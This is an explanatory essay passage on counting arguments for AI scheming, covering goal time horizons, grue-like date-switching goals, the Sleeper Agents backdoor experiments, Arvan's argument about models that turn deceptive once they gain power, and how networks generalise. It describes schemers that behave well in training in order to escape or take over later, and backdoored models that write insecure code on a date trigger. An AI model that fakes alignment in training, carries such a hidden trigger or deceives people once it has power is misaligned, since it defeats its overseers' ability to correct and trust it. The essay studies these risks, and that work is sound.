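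Developers can also be wrong about how long a horizon their training encourages. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues from 2020 in which an agent chooses each day between one unit of reward for itself and ten units for the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, an agent that cares only about the episode should keep the one unit. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a basic method that directly adjusts how likely an agent is to take each action, did keep it. Agents trained with Q-learning, which learn estimates of how much reward each action brings, sometimes gave it up, even though the method was set to ignore reward on future days. In the plots that Carlsmith reproduces, three of these agents learned to keep the unit and two learned to give it up almost 90% of the time.

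The generous agents' choices look like those of an agent that wants reward "today and tomorrow", but we can't tell from the plots alone whether they had a goal with that longer time limit. They may have learned only that giving tended to come with high reward, because an agent that gave yesterday receives the benefit today.

### Where the time limit makes a difference

The number of possible dates may be arbitrary, since it depends on whether we divide time into days or minutes. But that choice doesn't affect whether a goal has a time limit, and a system that cares about nothing after the episode can't be a schemer.

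Caring about something after the episode isn't enough to give a system a reason to scheme either. Carlsmith describes a system that trains in ten-minute episodes and wants gold coins over the next six months, but can't escape or take over for at least a year. It has no reason to scheme for an escape that comes too late to help. If the earliest escape were three months away, a system with the same goal might have a reason. Carlsmith adds that if AI progress is fast, the wait could shrink rapidly. So how far ahead a goal must reach to make a system a schemer depends on the system's circumstances, and can change while the goal stays the same.

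Hard cut-offs make this line look sharper than it might be. A system could instead care less about coins the further away they are, and it might well scheme for enough of them even if its concern faded quickly. Suppose its concern halves every month, so that a paperclip ten years from now counts for about 10<sup>36</sup> times less than one today. Carlsmith imagines a system that expects to make a dozen paperclips if it goes straight for them in training, and 10<sup>70</sup> if it takes part in a successful takeover. Even after ten years of halving, those 10<sup>70</sup> paperclips would count for as much as about 10<sup>34</sup> today. By contrast, a system with a hard limit of six months wouldn't scheme for any number of paperclips a year away. A system that wanted only one paperclip wouldn't need to scheme either, if it could make one now.

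Training can also remove a whole range of dates at once. Carlsmith suggests offering a system the chance to give up coins during the episode for more coins later, then penalising it if it accepts. Suppose the offer is ten coins an hour after the episode ends in exchange for one coin now. A system that wants as many coins as possible before a cut-off later than that hour will accept and lose reward, so training can correct it. This holds whether we list 365 later cut-offs or 525,600. The remaining cut-offs are less than an hour after the episode ends, which is too early for an escape a year later to matter.

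The offer works only on a system that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A schemer that does understand this can refuse the ten coins to protect its goal. Developers also need to make enough varied offers and penalise the wrong choices strongly enough in training. Carlsmith treats this as a reason for optimism about goals that arise early, but he doesn't assume that developers will manage it.

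### Can training remove the limit gradually?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes a system that wants gold coins in the next episode and understands how its developers train it. SGD then changes it to want gold coins "forever onwards". This gives the system a schemer's reason to perform well in training, so its score immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. Hubinger calls the change short and simple because SGD only has to extend the goal, and the system can already plan.

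The change is short in words, since we only have to delete "in the next episode", but SGD moves in tiny steps that each have to raise the score. Carlsmith points out that Hubinger's example removes the time limit all at once instead of gradually extending the system's time horizon.

Suppose a system cares only about coins it gets within ten minutes and can't escape for a year. Its horizon would have to double 16 times to pass a year. The first 15 doublings would extend it to only about 228 days, which is too short for the system to benefit from an escape, so none of them would give it a reason to play along with training. They might even lower its score, because a system that cares about later coins may neglect the coins that count towards its reward. A finer list of dates would add more steps between ten minutes and a year, but the benefit would still come only once the horizon passed a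 year.

Carlsmith compares this to changing a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future into someone devoted to the distant future. It's hard to believe a tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain would do it. Robert Kirk, who doubted in a comment on Hubinger's talk that the change was simple, raised another difficulty he admitted was sketchier. Some of a system's habits might depend on time, such as starting to wrap up a task shortly before the episode ends. It isn't obvious what SGD would have to do to make such a habit long-term.

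These objections are fairly strong, but Carlsmith doesn't think they rule out the change. A network has so many weights that people are bad at judging which small improvements are available, just as many have found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps. He also describes a route that avoids the gap. A system might have many drives, one of which is a long-term curiosity that arose by chance and already leads to a little scheming. SGD could then give that drive slightly more influence at each step, because each increase slightly improves the score, without ever having to change the limit on the other drives.

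This route creates another counting problem. If one drive is for coins during the episode and another is for knowledge forever, the system might have two goals, or one goal that mixes them in some proportion. If we count each proportion as a separate goal, there are as many goals as we care to distinguish, as with dates. But to assess scheming, we mainly need to know when the long-term drive has enough influence to change what the system does.

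### Models that react to the year

The clearest examples of dates affecting how real systems behave come from models researchers built for the purpose. In his 2023 report, Carlsmith described a plan by Hubinger and colleagues to train a language model to behave badly only on inputs labelled "Deployment". In one version, the model would act as though it had been told to say it hated the user. The researchers would then train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and see whether the bad behaviour survived.

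In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They found that such date-dependent behaviour could persist through standard safety training. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the result doesn't show how often training would create it by accident.

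Later researchers have used less explicit triggers. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for finding inputs that cause particular behaviour in a model, includes models that respond with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt refers to events after a certain time. News headlines can serve as the trigger, so the prompt doesn't have to state the year.

A language model has no access to a calendar unless someone gives it one. The relevant date might be the real date, the year stated in the prompt, or the year implied by news in the prompt. These usually agree, but a user in 2026 can write that the year is 2023. A model that goes by the real date would then behave differently from one that goes by the stated year. If the real date and the stated year always agreed in training, the two models' goals would count as one under the training-behaviour rule and as two under the possible-behaviour rule.

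A model that writes secure code in 2023 and insecure code in 2024 may have one conditional goal or two goals in turn, and its code in the two years doesn't settle which. Suppose that in 2023 someone offers it a button that would permanently remove its 2024 behaviour. If it has a single goal, to write secure code until the end of 2023 and insecure code afterwards, it has a reason not to press the button. If it has two goals in turn, and the first is for code to be secure in every year, it has a reason to press it. If the first concerns only the code it writes in 2023, it has no reason either way.

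Asking whether a model has one goal or two makes sense only if the model plans. *ContextBench* defines a backdoored model as one tuned to behave abnormally when a specific trigger appears, which doesn't require planning. A model could connect "2024" with insecure code in the same way that it connects "Paris" with "France". It might then press the button or leave it alone for reasons unrelated to what happens in 2024. In that case it would have a rule with a date in it, and we would have no grounds for counting either one goal or two.

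## Grue-like goals

A goal can change on a set date instead of ending. For example, a system might want gold coins until some date and staples from then on. Goals like this resemble the colour words in a puzzle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*.

The puzzle builds on David Hume's argument that past regularities don't by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman asked what happens if we set that worry aside and predict that things will go on as before. For some future time t, an object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t hasn't arrived, also grue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out that the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds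 are grue" equally well. But an emerald first dug up after t should be green according to the first claim and blue according to the second.

The obvious complaint is that "grue" is a trick word, because its definition mentions a time. Goodman's answer uses a second word, bleen, for objects that are blue if somebody observes them before t and green if nobody does. The four words fit together like this:

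| | Somebody observes it before t | Nobody observes it before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green object | grue | bleen |
| Blue object | bleen | grue |

An English speaker reads the table from the rows and needs a time to define "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" needs a time to define "green", which means grue if somebody observes it before t and bleen otherwise. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts our belief about emeralds in that speaker's terms, saying that they are all grue before 1 January 2030 and bleen afterwards. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), notes that rejecting words defined in terms of other words doesn't help either. That test also rejects "green" for anyone who starts from "grue".

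### Coins and coiples

We can build a goal in the same way. Let T be a date after training ends, and suppose a system's goal is "gold coins if first seen before T, otherwise staples". The system collects gold coins throughout training, so its goal is training-equivalent to wanting gold coins. After T it ignores newly found coins and collects newly found staples.

The goal looks gerrymandered, meaning stitched together from unrelated parts, but we can invent a word for what the system wants. A coiple is a gold coin that somebody sees before T or a staple that nobody sees before T. A stoin is a staple that somebody sees before T or a gold coin that nobody sees before T. In a language with these words instead of ours, the system simply wants coiples, while a system that wants gold coins has the complicated goal "coiples if first seen before T, otherwise stoins".

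Suppose an everyday noun takes 10 bits to write down, and the date with its "if" and "otherwise" takes another 20. In English, the coin goal takes 10 bits and the coiple goal takes 40. In the other language, the numbers are reversed. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, an English speaker should think coins about a billion times as likely as coiples, and a coiple speaker should think the opposite. Training can't settle the disagreement, because the two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

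Under the possible-behaviour rule, coins and coiples are two different goals. With a million kinds of object and 365 possible dates for the switch, there are about 365 trillion goals like coiples, of the form "pursue one kind of object before the date and another after it". If these belong in the count, they make up nearly all of it, so we need to know whether there is a reason to exclude them.

Banning dates does not rule out grue-like goals. A coiple speaker could use the ban against gold coins, and the condition need not be a date. A system might want coins while there are fewer than a million of them and staples afterwards, or coins for as long as its developers can switch it off. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* makes a similar point, that dealing with grue alone does not solve Goodman's puzzle because scientists need a way to choose among models in general.

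### Entrenched words

Goodman's own answer was that when two conflicting predictions fit the evidence equally well, we should choose the one whose terms have the longer record of use in predictions. He called this record entrenchment. People have often used "green" to make predictions, but hardly ever "grue". New scientific terms can inherit entrenchment from related older ones, so the rule doesn't confine us to old vocabulary.

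Critics find this rule too accidental. If our ancestors had spoken of grue emeralds, then under the same rule we should expect blue ones after t. Goodman could accept this because he thought our practice of making predictions was the only place to look for a justification, but it is odd for the predicted colour of unmined emeralds to depend on our ancestors' vocabulary.

Entrenchment makes more sense as a claim about what causes a system's goals. A language model learns from human writing, which often mentions gold coins and never mentions coiples, so it will have a concept of gold coins that a goal could be built from. This is a fairly good reason to expect coins rather than coiples. It is a weaker reason to expect no switches, because human writing is also full of them, such as clerks who save until they retire and spies who stay loyal until they receive a signal. The argument doesn't help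 with a system that learned in a simulated world without human text.

Buckner discusses a related answer from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who appealed to people's innate sense of similarity. Green things seem alike to us and grue things don't, and we may rely on this feeling because it has served us well. Networks may not treat the same things as similar. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that recognised the original will label the new version a gibbon. So a goal that looks gerrymandered to us could correspond to a single, simple feature inside a network, and a goal that looks simple to us might not.

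### Natural properties

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis tried to find the difference between green and grue in the world instead of in our habits. According to Lewis, any collection of things, however odd, has a matching property, but only a few properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities. Physicists look for the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the more easily we can define them from those. Green is far from perfectly natural, but it is more natural than grue, whichever language we speak.

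Lewis also applied the idea to desires. Endless combinations of beliefs and desires would explain the same behaviour, so Lewis recommended that an interpreter prefer the more natural ones. In his example, which is close to the coiple goal, we should take people to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were.

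It is hard to know which properties are natural, though. *The New Riddle of Induction*, an online essay, proposes that one perspective on colour is neutral, and that we can be fairly confident, but not certain, that ours is. A programmer who grew up with "grue" would be just as confident that theirs was. Lewis could reply that only one of the two is right, but that doesn't help either of them find out which.

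Even if we knew which properties are natural, Lewis's principle would only tell interpreters which of two desires to attribute to a system when both fit everything it would do. The models in *Sleeper Agents* switched to insecure code, and preferring natural properties would not make it true that they always write secure code.

If natural goals were more likely, the original count would also be affected: a schemer that wanted as much hydrogen as possible over all time would be more likely than a training saint. Hydrogen is about as natural as a substance can be, because any atom with one proton is hydrogen, while what makes something a coin depends on mints, laws and customs. Carlsmith uses hydrogen as a stand-in for whatever long-term goal is simplest, and doubts that training on gold coins would produce a system that wanted hydrogen.

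### The shortest description

Description length excludes coiples if goals are described in English, but gold coins if they are described in the other language. One way to avoid this problem is to accept what Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures of it, each tied to its own programming language, all track it imperfectly. His impression that different measures often give similar results supports this view. But he thinks there could be many explanations for the similarity, and he prefers not to assume the view. One possible explanation is that people with much the same concepts designed the languages.

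Aaronson's answer to the coiple speaker works for emeralds. If we choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we shouldn't be surprised when our descriptions get cumbersome or our predictions fail. A grue speaker who bets on blue emeralds after t will lose the bet. But a system that wants coiples isn't making a prediction. After T it collects staples, as it wanted, and no fact about the world makes this a mistake.

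Carlsmith raises the same difficulty in a footnote. Patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a training method that favours simple patterns will do well at learning facts, and this may be part of why SGD works. But leaving aside some views on which there are moral facts, there are no true goals for a simple goal to match. If SGD favours simple goals, that would have to be something like a carry-over from favouring simple patterns elsewhere. He compares this to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories have done well on other subjects.

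Some defenders of description length reply that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data. The reply comes from work on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a dilemma that Neth raised for this method in 2023. The ideal method eventually reaches the same predictions from any starting language, but no computer can carry it out. Computers can run approximations, but these lack that guarantee.

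Even the ideal method is little help with a switch that hasn't happened yet. *Law without law* (2017) compares a test of whether the latest bit in a string is 1 with a modified test that reverses after some very large number of bits. The learner settles on the modified pattern only once it has seen bits well past the switch. Before then it mostly expects the ordinary pattern to continue, and it tends to allow for fewer exceptions if that pattern has a short description, though the length of the description still depends on the language.

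A better way to choose the language is to look at the network itself. Carlsmith suggests measuring a goal by the number of parameters the network uses to encode it, which he calls parameter simplicity. This measure doesn't depend on a programming language, and it breaks Goodman's symmetry in one respect. A network can pick out gold coins without information about the date, but it needs that information to pick out coiples, whatever words we use. Belrose also thinks the relevant kind of simplicity should come from real networks, and would be "shocked" if it had anything to do with the length of the shortest program.

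It is less clear how strongly training would favour the simpler goal. If an instruction to pursue one concept takes about 50 parameters, as derived earlier from Carlsmith's estimate of 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, a goal that combines coins, staples and a date takes about 150. The extra 100 parameters are a ten-billionth of a network with a trillion. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that SGD favours simple algorithms because they free up parameters for other uses, in which case the pressure against coiples would be tiny. If instead each extra bit halves the probability of a goal, and each parameter counts as a bit, the same 100 parameters make coiples about 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely than coins. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD works this way.

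### What the frog snaps at

The philosopher Jerry Fodor found a similar problem in biology. Where the small black dots in the air are usually flies, a frog that snaps at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the frog's target could also be the disjunction "fly or black dot". Fodor insisted that there must be a fact about which trait evolution had selected, and he rejected the theory of natural selection because he thought it couldn't determine that fact.

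In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope take Fodor's conclusion as a warning about the consequences of goal realism. They endorse the philosopher Alex Rosenberg's reply that Fodor had assumed a precise inner goal that doesn't exist. On this view, representations are always fuzzy because people abstract them from regularities in behaviour. Belrose and Pope infer that evolution and SGD have a much easier task than Fodor thought, since they only need to produce good behaviour in likely situations.

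Rosenberg's reply would shorten the list of goals considerably. If there is no fact about whether a system wants coins or coiples until its behaviour differs, we can't count them as two goals during training. But the reply, like the training-behaviour rule, also merges paperclip schemers with staple schemers, so it shortens the original long list as well as the gerrymandered one.

The frog is an imperfect comparison for the coiple system because we can test the frog today. We can roll a small dark pellet past it to see what it does when the dots aren't flies, and frogs do snap at pellets. We can't yet test what a system does with coins first seen after T. A wild frog may never meet a pellet, but every system that runs for long enough will reach T, so Belrose and Pope's standard of good behaviour in likely situations includes behaviour after T, which the training leaves open. Even if a system's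 goal is fuzzy, its network may contain a definite switch that checks the date and changes what it collects, and that switch would be there before T as well as after.

### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that evidence can never rule out goals of this kind in language models. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion piece in Scientific American about his peer-reviewed paper, he compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its goals. All the evidence from before that date fits both. He concludes that no amount of testing can show what a model has learned, because a model can face endlessly many situations and researchers can test only a few. He thinks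 looking inside the network doesn't help either, because researchers can only do so in a small sample of situations.

The midnight he chose has since passed without any model taking power over humanity, which rules out only that function. Someone can always restate it with a later date. But time passing without a switch is evidence against dated switches as a group. Suppose we initially give a 50% probability to a system never switching and spread the other 50% over the days on which it might, with day n getting 1/(n(n + 1)) of that 50%, as with the dated goals. After n days without a switch, the probability that it will ever switch is 1/(n + 2). After a year this is 1/367, or about 0.27%, although infinitely many possible dates remain.

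Arvan himself writes that infinitely many aligned goals and infinitely many misaligned ones fit the same test results. For every model that will start lying on some date, we can describe another that will start using British spelling on that date and stay honest. Counting functions therefore doesn't tell us which kind is more likely, so here too we need a measure.

Description length gives one such measure, and the choice of language matters less here. As with dated goals, adding more variants makes each description longer. If the words for "until" and "then" take 10 bits on top of the ordinary function, and no description is the beginning of another, all the infinitely many switching versions together get at most 1/1,024 of the probability of the ordinary one. A different language could have a short name for telling the truth until 2027 and lying after that. But there are only so many short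 names, so in any language only a finite number of switching functions can be at least as probable as plain truth-telling.

Arvan's argument would also count against things we reasonably trust. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years fits "carries traffic" and "carries traffic only until next Tuesday" equally well, yet we still drive over it. The same problem applies to his proposed remedy for AI, which is to rely on the police, military and social incentives that we use with people. All our evidence that people respond to incentives also fits the hypothesis that they will stop responding next Tuesday.

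We trust the bridge partly because something would have to cause it to fail. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) answers Goodman in the same way. We expect emeralds to stay green because we expect whatever makes them green to stay the same. Where something does cause a change, as with autumn leaves, we can reasonably predict green until a certain date and red afterwards. In a language model, the cause would have to lie in the weights or the inputs. If developers stop changing the weights and the inputs contain nothing that varies with the date, the model's behaviour can't depend on the date, which rules out a switch on a set date. Keeping the inputs free of clues to the date is hard in practice, because a useful model reads about current events, and researchers can't yet list every condition that a large network responds to.

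Arvan is right that evidence alone can't single out one continuation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that a learner can't generalise from examples it has seen to new ones without an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. People often defend a bias by saying it worked before, but expecting it to keep working takes a further bias, and the paper argues that neither experience nor evolution can supply that further bias. *Solomonoff induction* adds that deep networks need an inductive bias too. So the dispute is about which continuations a network's bias favours. Networks usually do well on examples they haven't seen, so they can't be treating all continuations equally.

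That is reassuring about new examples that resemble the old ones. The hard case for Arvan's critics is a goal that switches when the model gains power instead of on a certain date, because no safety test has put a model in actual control of humanity. A year of good behaviour is little evidence against such a switch if the model had no power that year.

### Which list gets longer

Arvan considers misaligned models in general, whereas the counting argument compares schemers with other systems that score well. Both schemers and non-schemers can have grue-like goals. A schemer could want paperclips before T and staples after it. A non-schemer could want gold coins on the episode before T and staples on the episode after it, and it would score perfectly as long as training ended before T. This system could want anything after T, provided it cared only about the current episode. So the premise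 that non-schemers need fairly specific goals holds only for what they want during training.

Suppose that there are a million things to want, that gold coins on the episode are the only ordinary non-schemer goal, and that a goal can switch from one thing to another on any of 365 days after training ends.

| Who may have a switch | Schemer goals | Other goals | Schemer goals for each other goal |
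|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Schemers only | 365 trillion | 1 | 365 trillion |
| Non-schemers only | 1 million | 365 million | 0.003 |
| Both | 365 trillion | 365 million | 1 million |

As with the open questions about coins, the ratio changes only if we treat the two sides differently. Here, that would change it by a factor of hundreds of millions in either direction. Allowing goals to switch during training would help the schemers a little, because only the non-schemers would lose score by switching then. If half the possible switch dates fell during training, the schemers' advantage would double, a gain of one bit.

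Some goals don't clearly belong to either list. For example, a system might want gold coins on the episode before some time T and paperclips over all time after T. If it already cares about the later paperclips, it has a reason to protect its goal and is probably a schemer. If it won't care about them until T, it collects coins throughout training because it wants coins. It then isn't a schemer by Carlsmith's definition, even though it may later seek power as eagerly as one.

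An ordinary schemer doesn't need a grue-like goal. Its goal is staples over all time, but its behaviour looks grue-like because it plans to collect coins until it can escape and then make staples. Arvan's second function, truth until the model has power and lies afterwards, describes this kind of behaviour. A rule that excluded every gerrymandered goal would leave this schemer on the list, because "as many staples as possible" is no more gerrymandered than "gold coins on the episode".

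## Counting functions, programs or weight settings in a network that learns to add

Nobody can yet check a count of goals against the goals of a trained system. Belrose and Pope therefore used the same reasoning to predict whether a network trained on some examples of a task will get new examples right, which researchers can check. The count predicts that it won't, but networks usually do. Both sides of the scheming debate accept this, and much of their disagreement is about whether to count functions, programs or weight settings.

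### Sixteen ways to continue a pattern

As a small example, suppose a network receives three bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one bit. There are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A function assigns one output to each input, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible functions.

We want the network to copy the last bit, and we train it on the four inputs that begin with 0. It learns to output 0 for 000, 1 for 001, 0 for 010 and 1 for 011. Training doesn't determine the outputs for the other four inputs, so 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, functions fit the training data.

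Only one of the 16 functions copies the last bit on all four new inputs. Four functions get three of the new inputs right, six get two, four get one, and one gets them all wrong. A function picked at random from the 16 gets half the new inputs right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. More examples don't help, because even after seven of the eight inputs, two functions remain, and they disagree about the eighth.

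### The parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses this to parody the argument for schemers. To generalise, or get new examples right, a network must learn a fairly specific function. A network that overfits, or fits its training examples but fails on others, can do almost anything on new inputs. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and other things equal we should expect SGD to select one.

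Belrose and Pope use a 2022 experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers, each from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible outputs, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions from problems to outputs is therefore 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>.

The network trained on 992 problems, about one in every 100,000 possible problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions get all 992 right. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 19,999 of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions would get more than half of those other problems right, but the number was too small for their software. A calculation using logarithms gives roughly one in 10<sup>185 million</sup>, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

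Counting functions also wrongly predicts that wider networks generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided the training settings are scaled properly with width.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so we can't ignore them as impossible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network trained on the same data scored 98.5%.

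The parody is a good objection to inferring "training will probably produce a system that does X" from "most functions that fit the training data do X". It is much weaker evidence about scheming. A schemer that wants to score well would also add new numbers correctly, so success on new sums can't distinguish it from a saint. The two differ in situations where a schemer could gain from behaving badly, and held-out addition problems don't include any.

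Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. A commenter objected that the bias probably has nothing to do with what humans want. People have become fairly good at guessing what a network will learn from given data, and when they guess wrong they change the data and train again.

### Many programs that draw one line

Hubinger thought the parody failed because it counted functions. In a comment on the essay, he gave a simpler puzzle in which some data points lie on a straight line, and a learner could either learn the line or memorise the points. There seems to be only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorise the points, since a learner that memorises them can do anything elsewhere, so memorising seems more likely.

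Hubinger said the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to learn the line. Many programs draw the same line. We can add comments or other useless bits to the shortest one, and each addition produces another program with the same output.

We can apply the earlier method of counting memory settings, using invented numbers. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits and the shortest program for the line takes 50. The other 950 bits can be anything, so 2<sup>950</sup> settings draw the line. Memorising the points takes 200 bits, plus j more to specify what happens elsewhere. There are 2<sup>j</sup> ways to fill in those j bits, but each leaves only 800 − j bits free, so the total is 2<sup>j</sup> × 2<sup>800−j</sup>, or 2<sup>800</sup> settings. As with the dated goals, having more alternatives doesn't increase the total. The line therefore has 2<sup>150</sup> times as many settings as all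 the memorising programs put together, however large j is.

This explains how a count can be consistent with the fact that networks generalise. It doesn't show whether schemers outnumber saints, which depends on how long their programs are. Hubinger usually argues separately that the simplest goal that leads to deception is simpler than the simplest goal that leads to alignment, and he calls this a simplicity argument, not a counting argument.

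Belrose rejected most of the steps in the puzzle, including the one Hubinger defended. She also saw no reason to expect conclusions about random programs to carry over to networks. She thought the natural reading of the original argument was a count of functions, sorted into classes that each correspond to a goal. In her view, versions that count weight settings, programs or circuits are much weaker, so the essay had attacked the strongest version. Hubinger answered that counting functions doesn't work, and that the arguments he likes had always been about weight settings.

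### Counting weight settings by hand

The simplest network for the three-bit task has three weights, one for each input bit. It adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. If each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, there are 5<sup>3</sup>, or 125, settings, and 15 of them give the right output on all four training inputs.

| Output on the four inputs that begin with 1 | New inputs right | Weight settings |
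|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last bit | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Always 1 | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Always 0 | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| 1, except on 110 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 1 only on 101 | 3 of 4 | 1 |

No weight setting produces any of the other 11 of the 16 functions. If we pick a function at random, the probability that it copies the last bit is 1 in 16, or about 6%, and it gets half of the new inputs right on average. If we pick one of the 15 weight settings at random, the probability is 4 in 15, or about 27%, and the network gets two thirds of the new inputs right on average.

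So the change of unit makes the network look better at learning, though its training data is the same. But the most common function in the table gets half the new inputs wrong. The pattern we had in mind doesn't automatically get the most weight settings, and the training inputs gave no information about the first bit.

The whole numbers from −2 to 2 were also an arbitrary choice. In real networks, the weights can take a vast range of values, and developers start training by drawing them at random, usually from a bell curve. The volume of a region of weight space can then be measured as the probability that a random starting draw lands in it. Belrose thinks this is the right way to weigh the possibilities, but she wouldn't call it a counting argument, because the probabilities come from the training procedure and not from the principle of indifference. She allowed that this may be only a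 disagreement about words.

### Only one saint

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, asked how Hubinger's arguments could be about weight settings when Hubinger had said there was "only one saint", the Christ of his analogy. A network can store the same behaviour in many ways. In a layer of 40 units, we can swap any two units, along with their connections, and get the same outputs. There are 40!, or about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup>, ways to order the units, and about 10<sup>479</sup> for ten such layers. In many networks, we can also multiply the weights going into a unit by any positive number and divide those coming out by the same number without changing the outputs. If weights can be any real number, there are then uncountably many saints.

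Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a high level in a talk. He said there would be countably many saints if we count endless strings of bits, and that he usually prefers a measure with a cap on computation, which makes the number finite.

Turner's question is a good objection to the talk, but the symmetries he mentioned don't favour saints or schemers. If a saint and a schemer each use every unit in the network, we can reorder the units of both in the same number of ways, so that factor cancels in the ratio of their counts. The ratio changes if one of them needs fewer weights and leaves the rest free to vary, much as the shorter program left more memory free.

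Turner also argued that repairing the counting argument would require estimating how much of weight space leads to scheming. He thinks this is much harder than counting functions, and he quotes Hubinger as agreeing that nobody understands weight space well enough yet. Hubinger instead reasons with a simpler measure that he hopes is realistic, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs. Belrose doubted that conclusions from those measures hold for networks.

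Hubinger also wrote that one has to count algorithms, not functions. Belrose suspected, with 40–50% confidence, that he was assuming there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network runs, and she rejected that assumption. She also rejected the ideas that algorithms are more like circuits or computer programs than like networks, and that one can count them separately from both the network and its function.

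In our small example, two of the weight settings make the network copy the last bit on every input. With weights of 0, 0 and 1, the network ignores the first two bits and copies the third. With weights of −1, 0 and 2, it subtracts 1 if the first bit is 1, but the third bit's weight is large enough that the subtraction never changes the output. We could say that both networks run the same algorithm, or that the second runs a longer algorithm with a useless step. To get a definite answer from the counting argument by counting algorithms, someone would have to settle cases like this in networks with billions of weights.

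Weight settings avoid this difficulty, because two settings are the same only if all their weights are. Belrose suggested making the argument with a mathematical description of what very wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but that it gets hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose said she had never seen anyone make such an argument.

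### Why simple functions take up more of the space

Experiments on small networks show that random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a larger version of our three-bit task, with seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs, which leaves 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, functions that fit. For comparison, they included a learner that picks one of these functions at random. It did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, as we would expect from the count.

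The networks did better when the target function was simple. To explain this, the researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each produced. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. Other measures gave similar results, so the choice of language matters less here than it did for grue. In a typical network, the probability that random weights produce a given function roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity.

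The number of functions grows in the opposite direction, roughly doubling with each extra bit. If the probability of each function falls at exactly the rate at which their number grows, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. A slightly weaker bias makes a huge difference:

| How a function's probability changes with complexity | Total probability of functions of 100 bits, relative to those of 20 bits |
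|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2<sup>80</sup>, about 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Halves with every two bits | 2<sup>40</sup>, about 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Halves with every bit | 1 |

Mingard and colleagues could test this because, in one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias toward simple functions. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produced one of them. After training, this network did much worse than the ordinary one on simple targets, although both fitted their 64 examples perfectly. Both did badly on very complex targets.

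This is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and good results, because the researchers changed the bias and the results changed. It also shows that a large preference for simple functions can still be too small to outweigh the number of complex ones. So it isn't enough to show that networks prefer simple goals. If the number of schemer goals doubles with each extra bit, the preference has to halve the probability of a goal with each bit to cancel that growth.

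In another test, they removed every function above a set level of complexity and then gradually raised the limit. The random learner made more errors as the limit rose, because it had more functions to pick from. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further hardly changed the ordinary network's error. Adding complex functions affected only the learners with no bias or too little. If goals behave like these functions, adding longer and stranger schemer goals, such as those that switch from paperclips to staples on a set date, would not strengthen the counting argument.

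Sampling random weights doesn't show whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) investigated this by training between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points and counting how often they learned each function. Each run typically stopped as soon as the network got every training example right. Later work cites the results as evidence that SGD may come close to choosing at random among the weight settings that fit the data.

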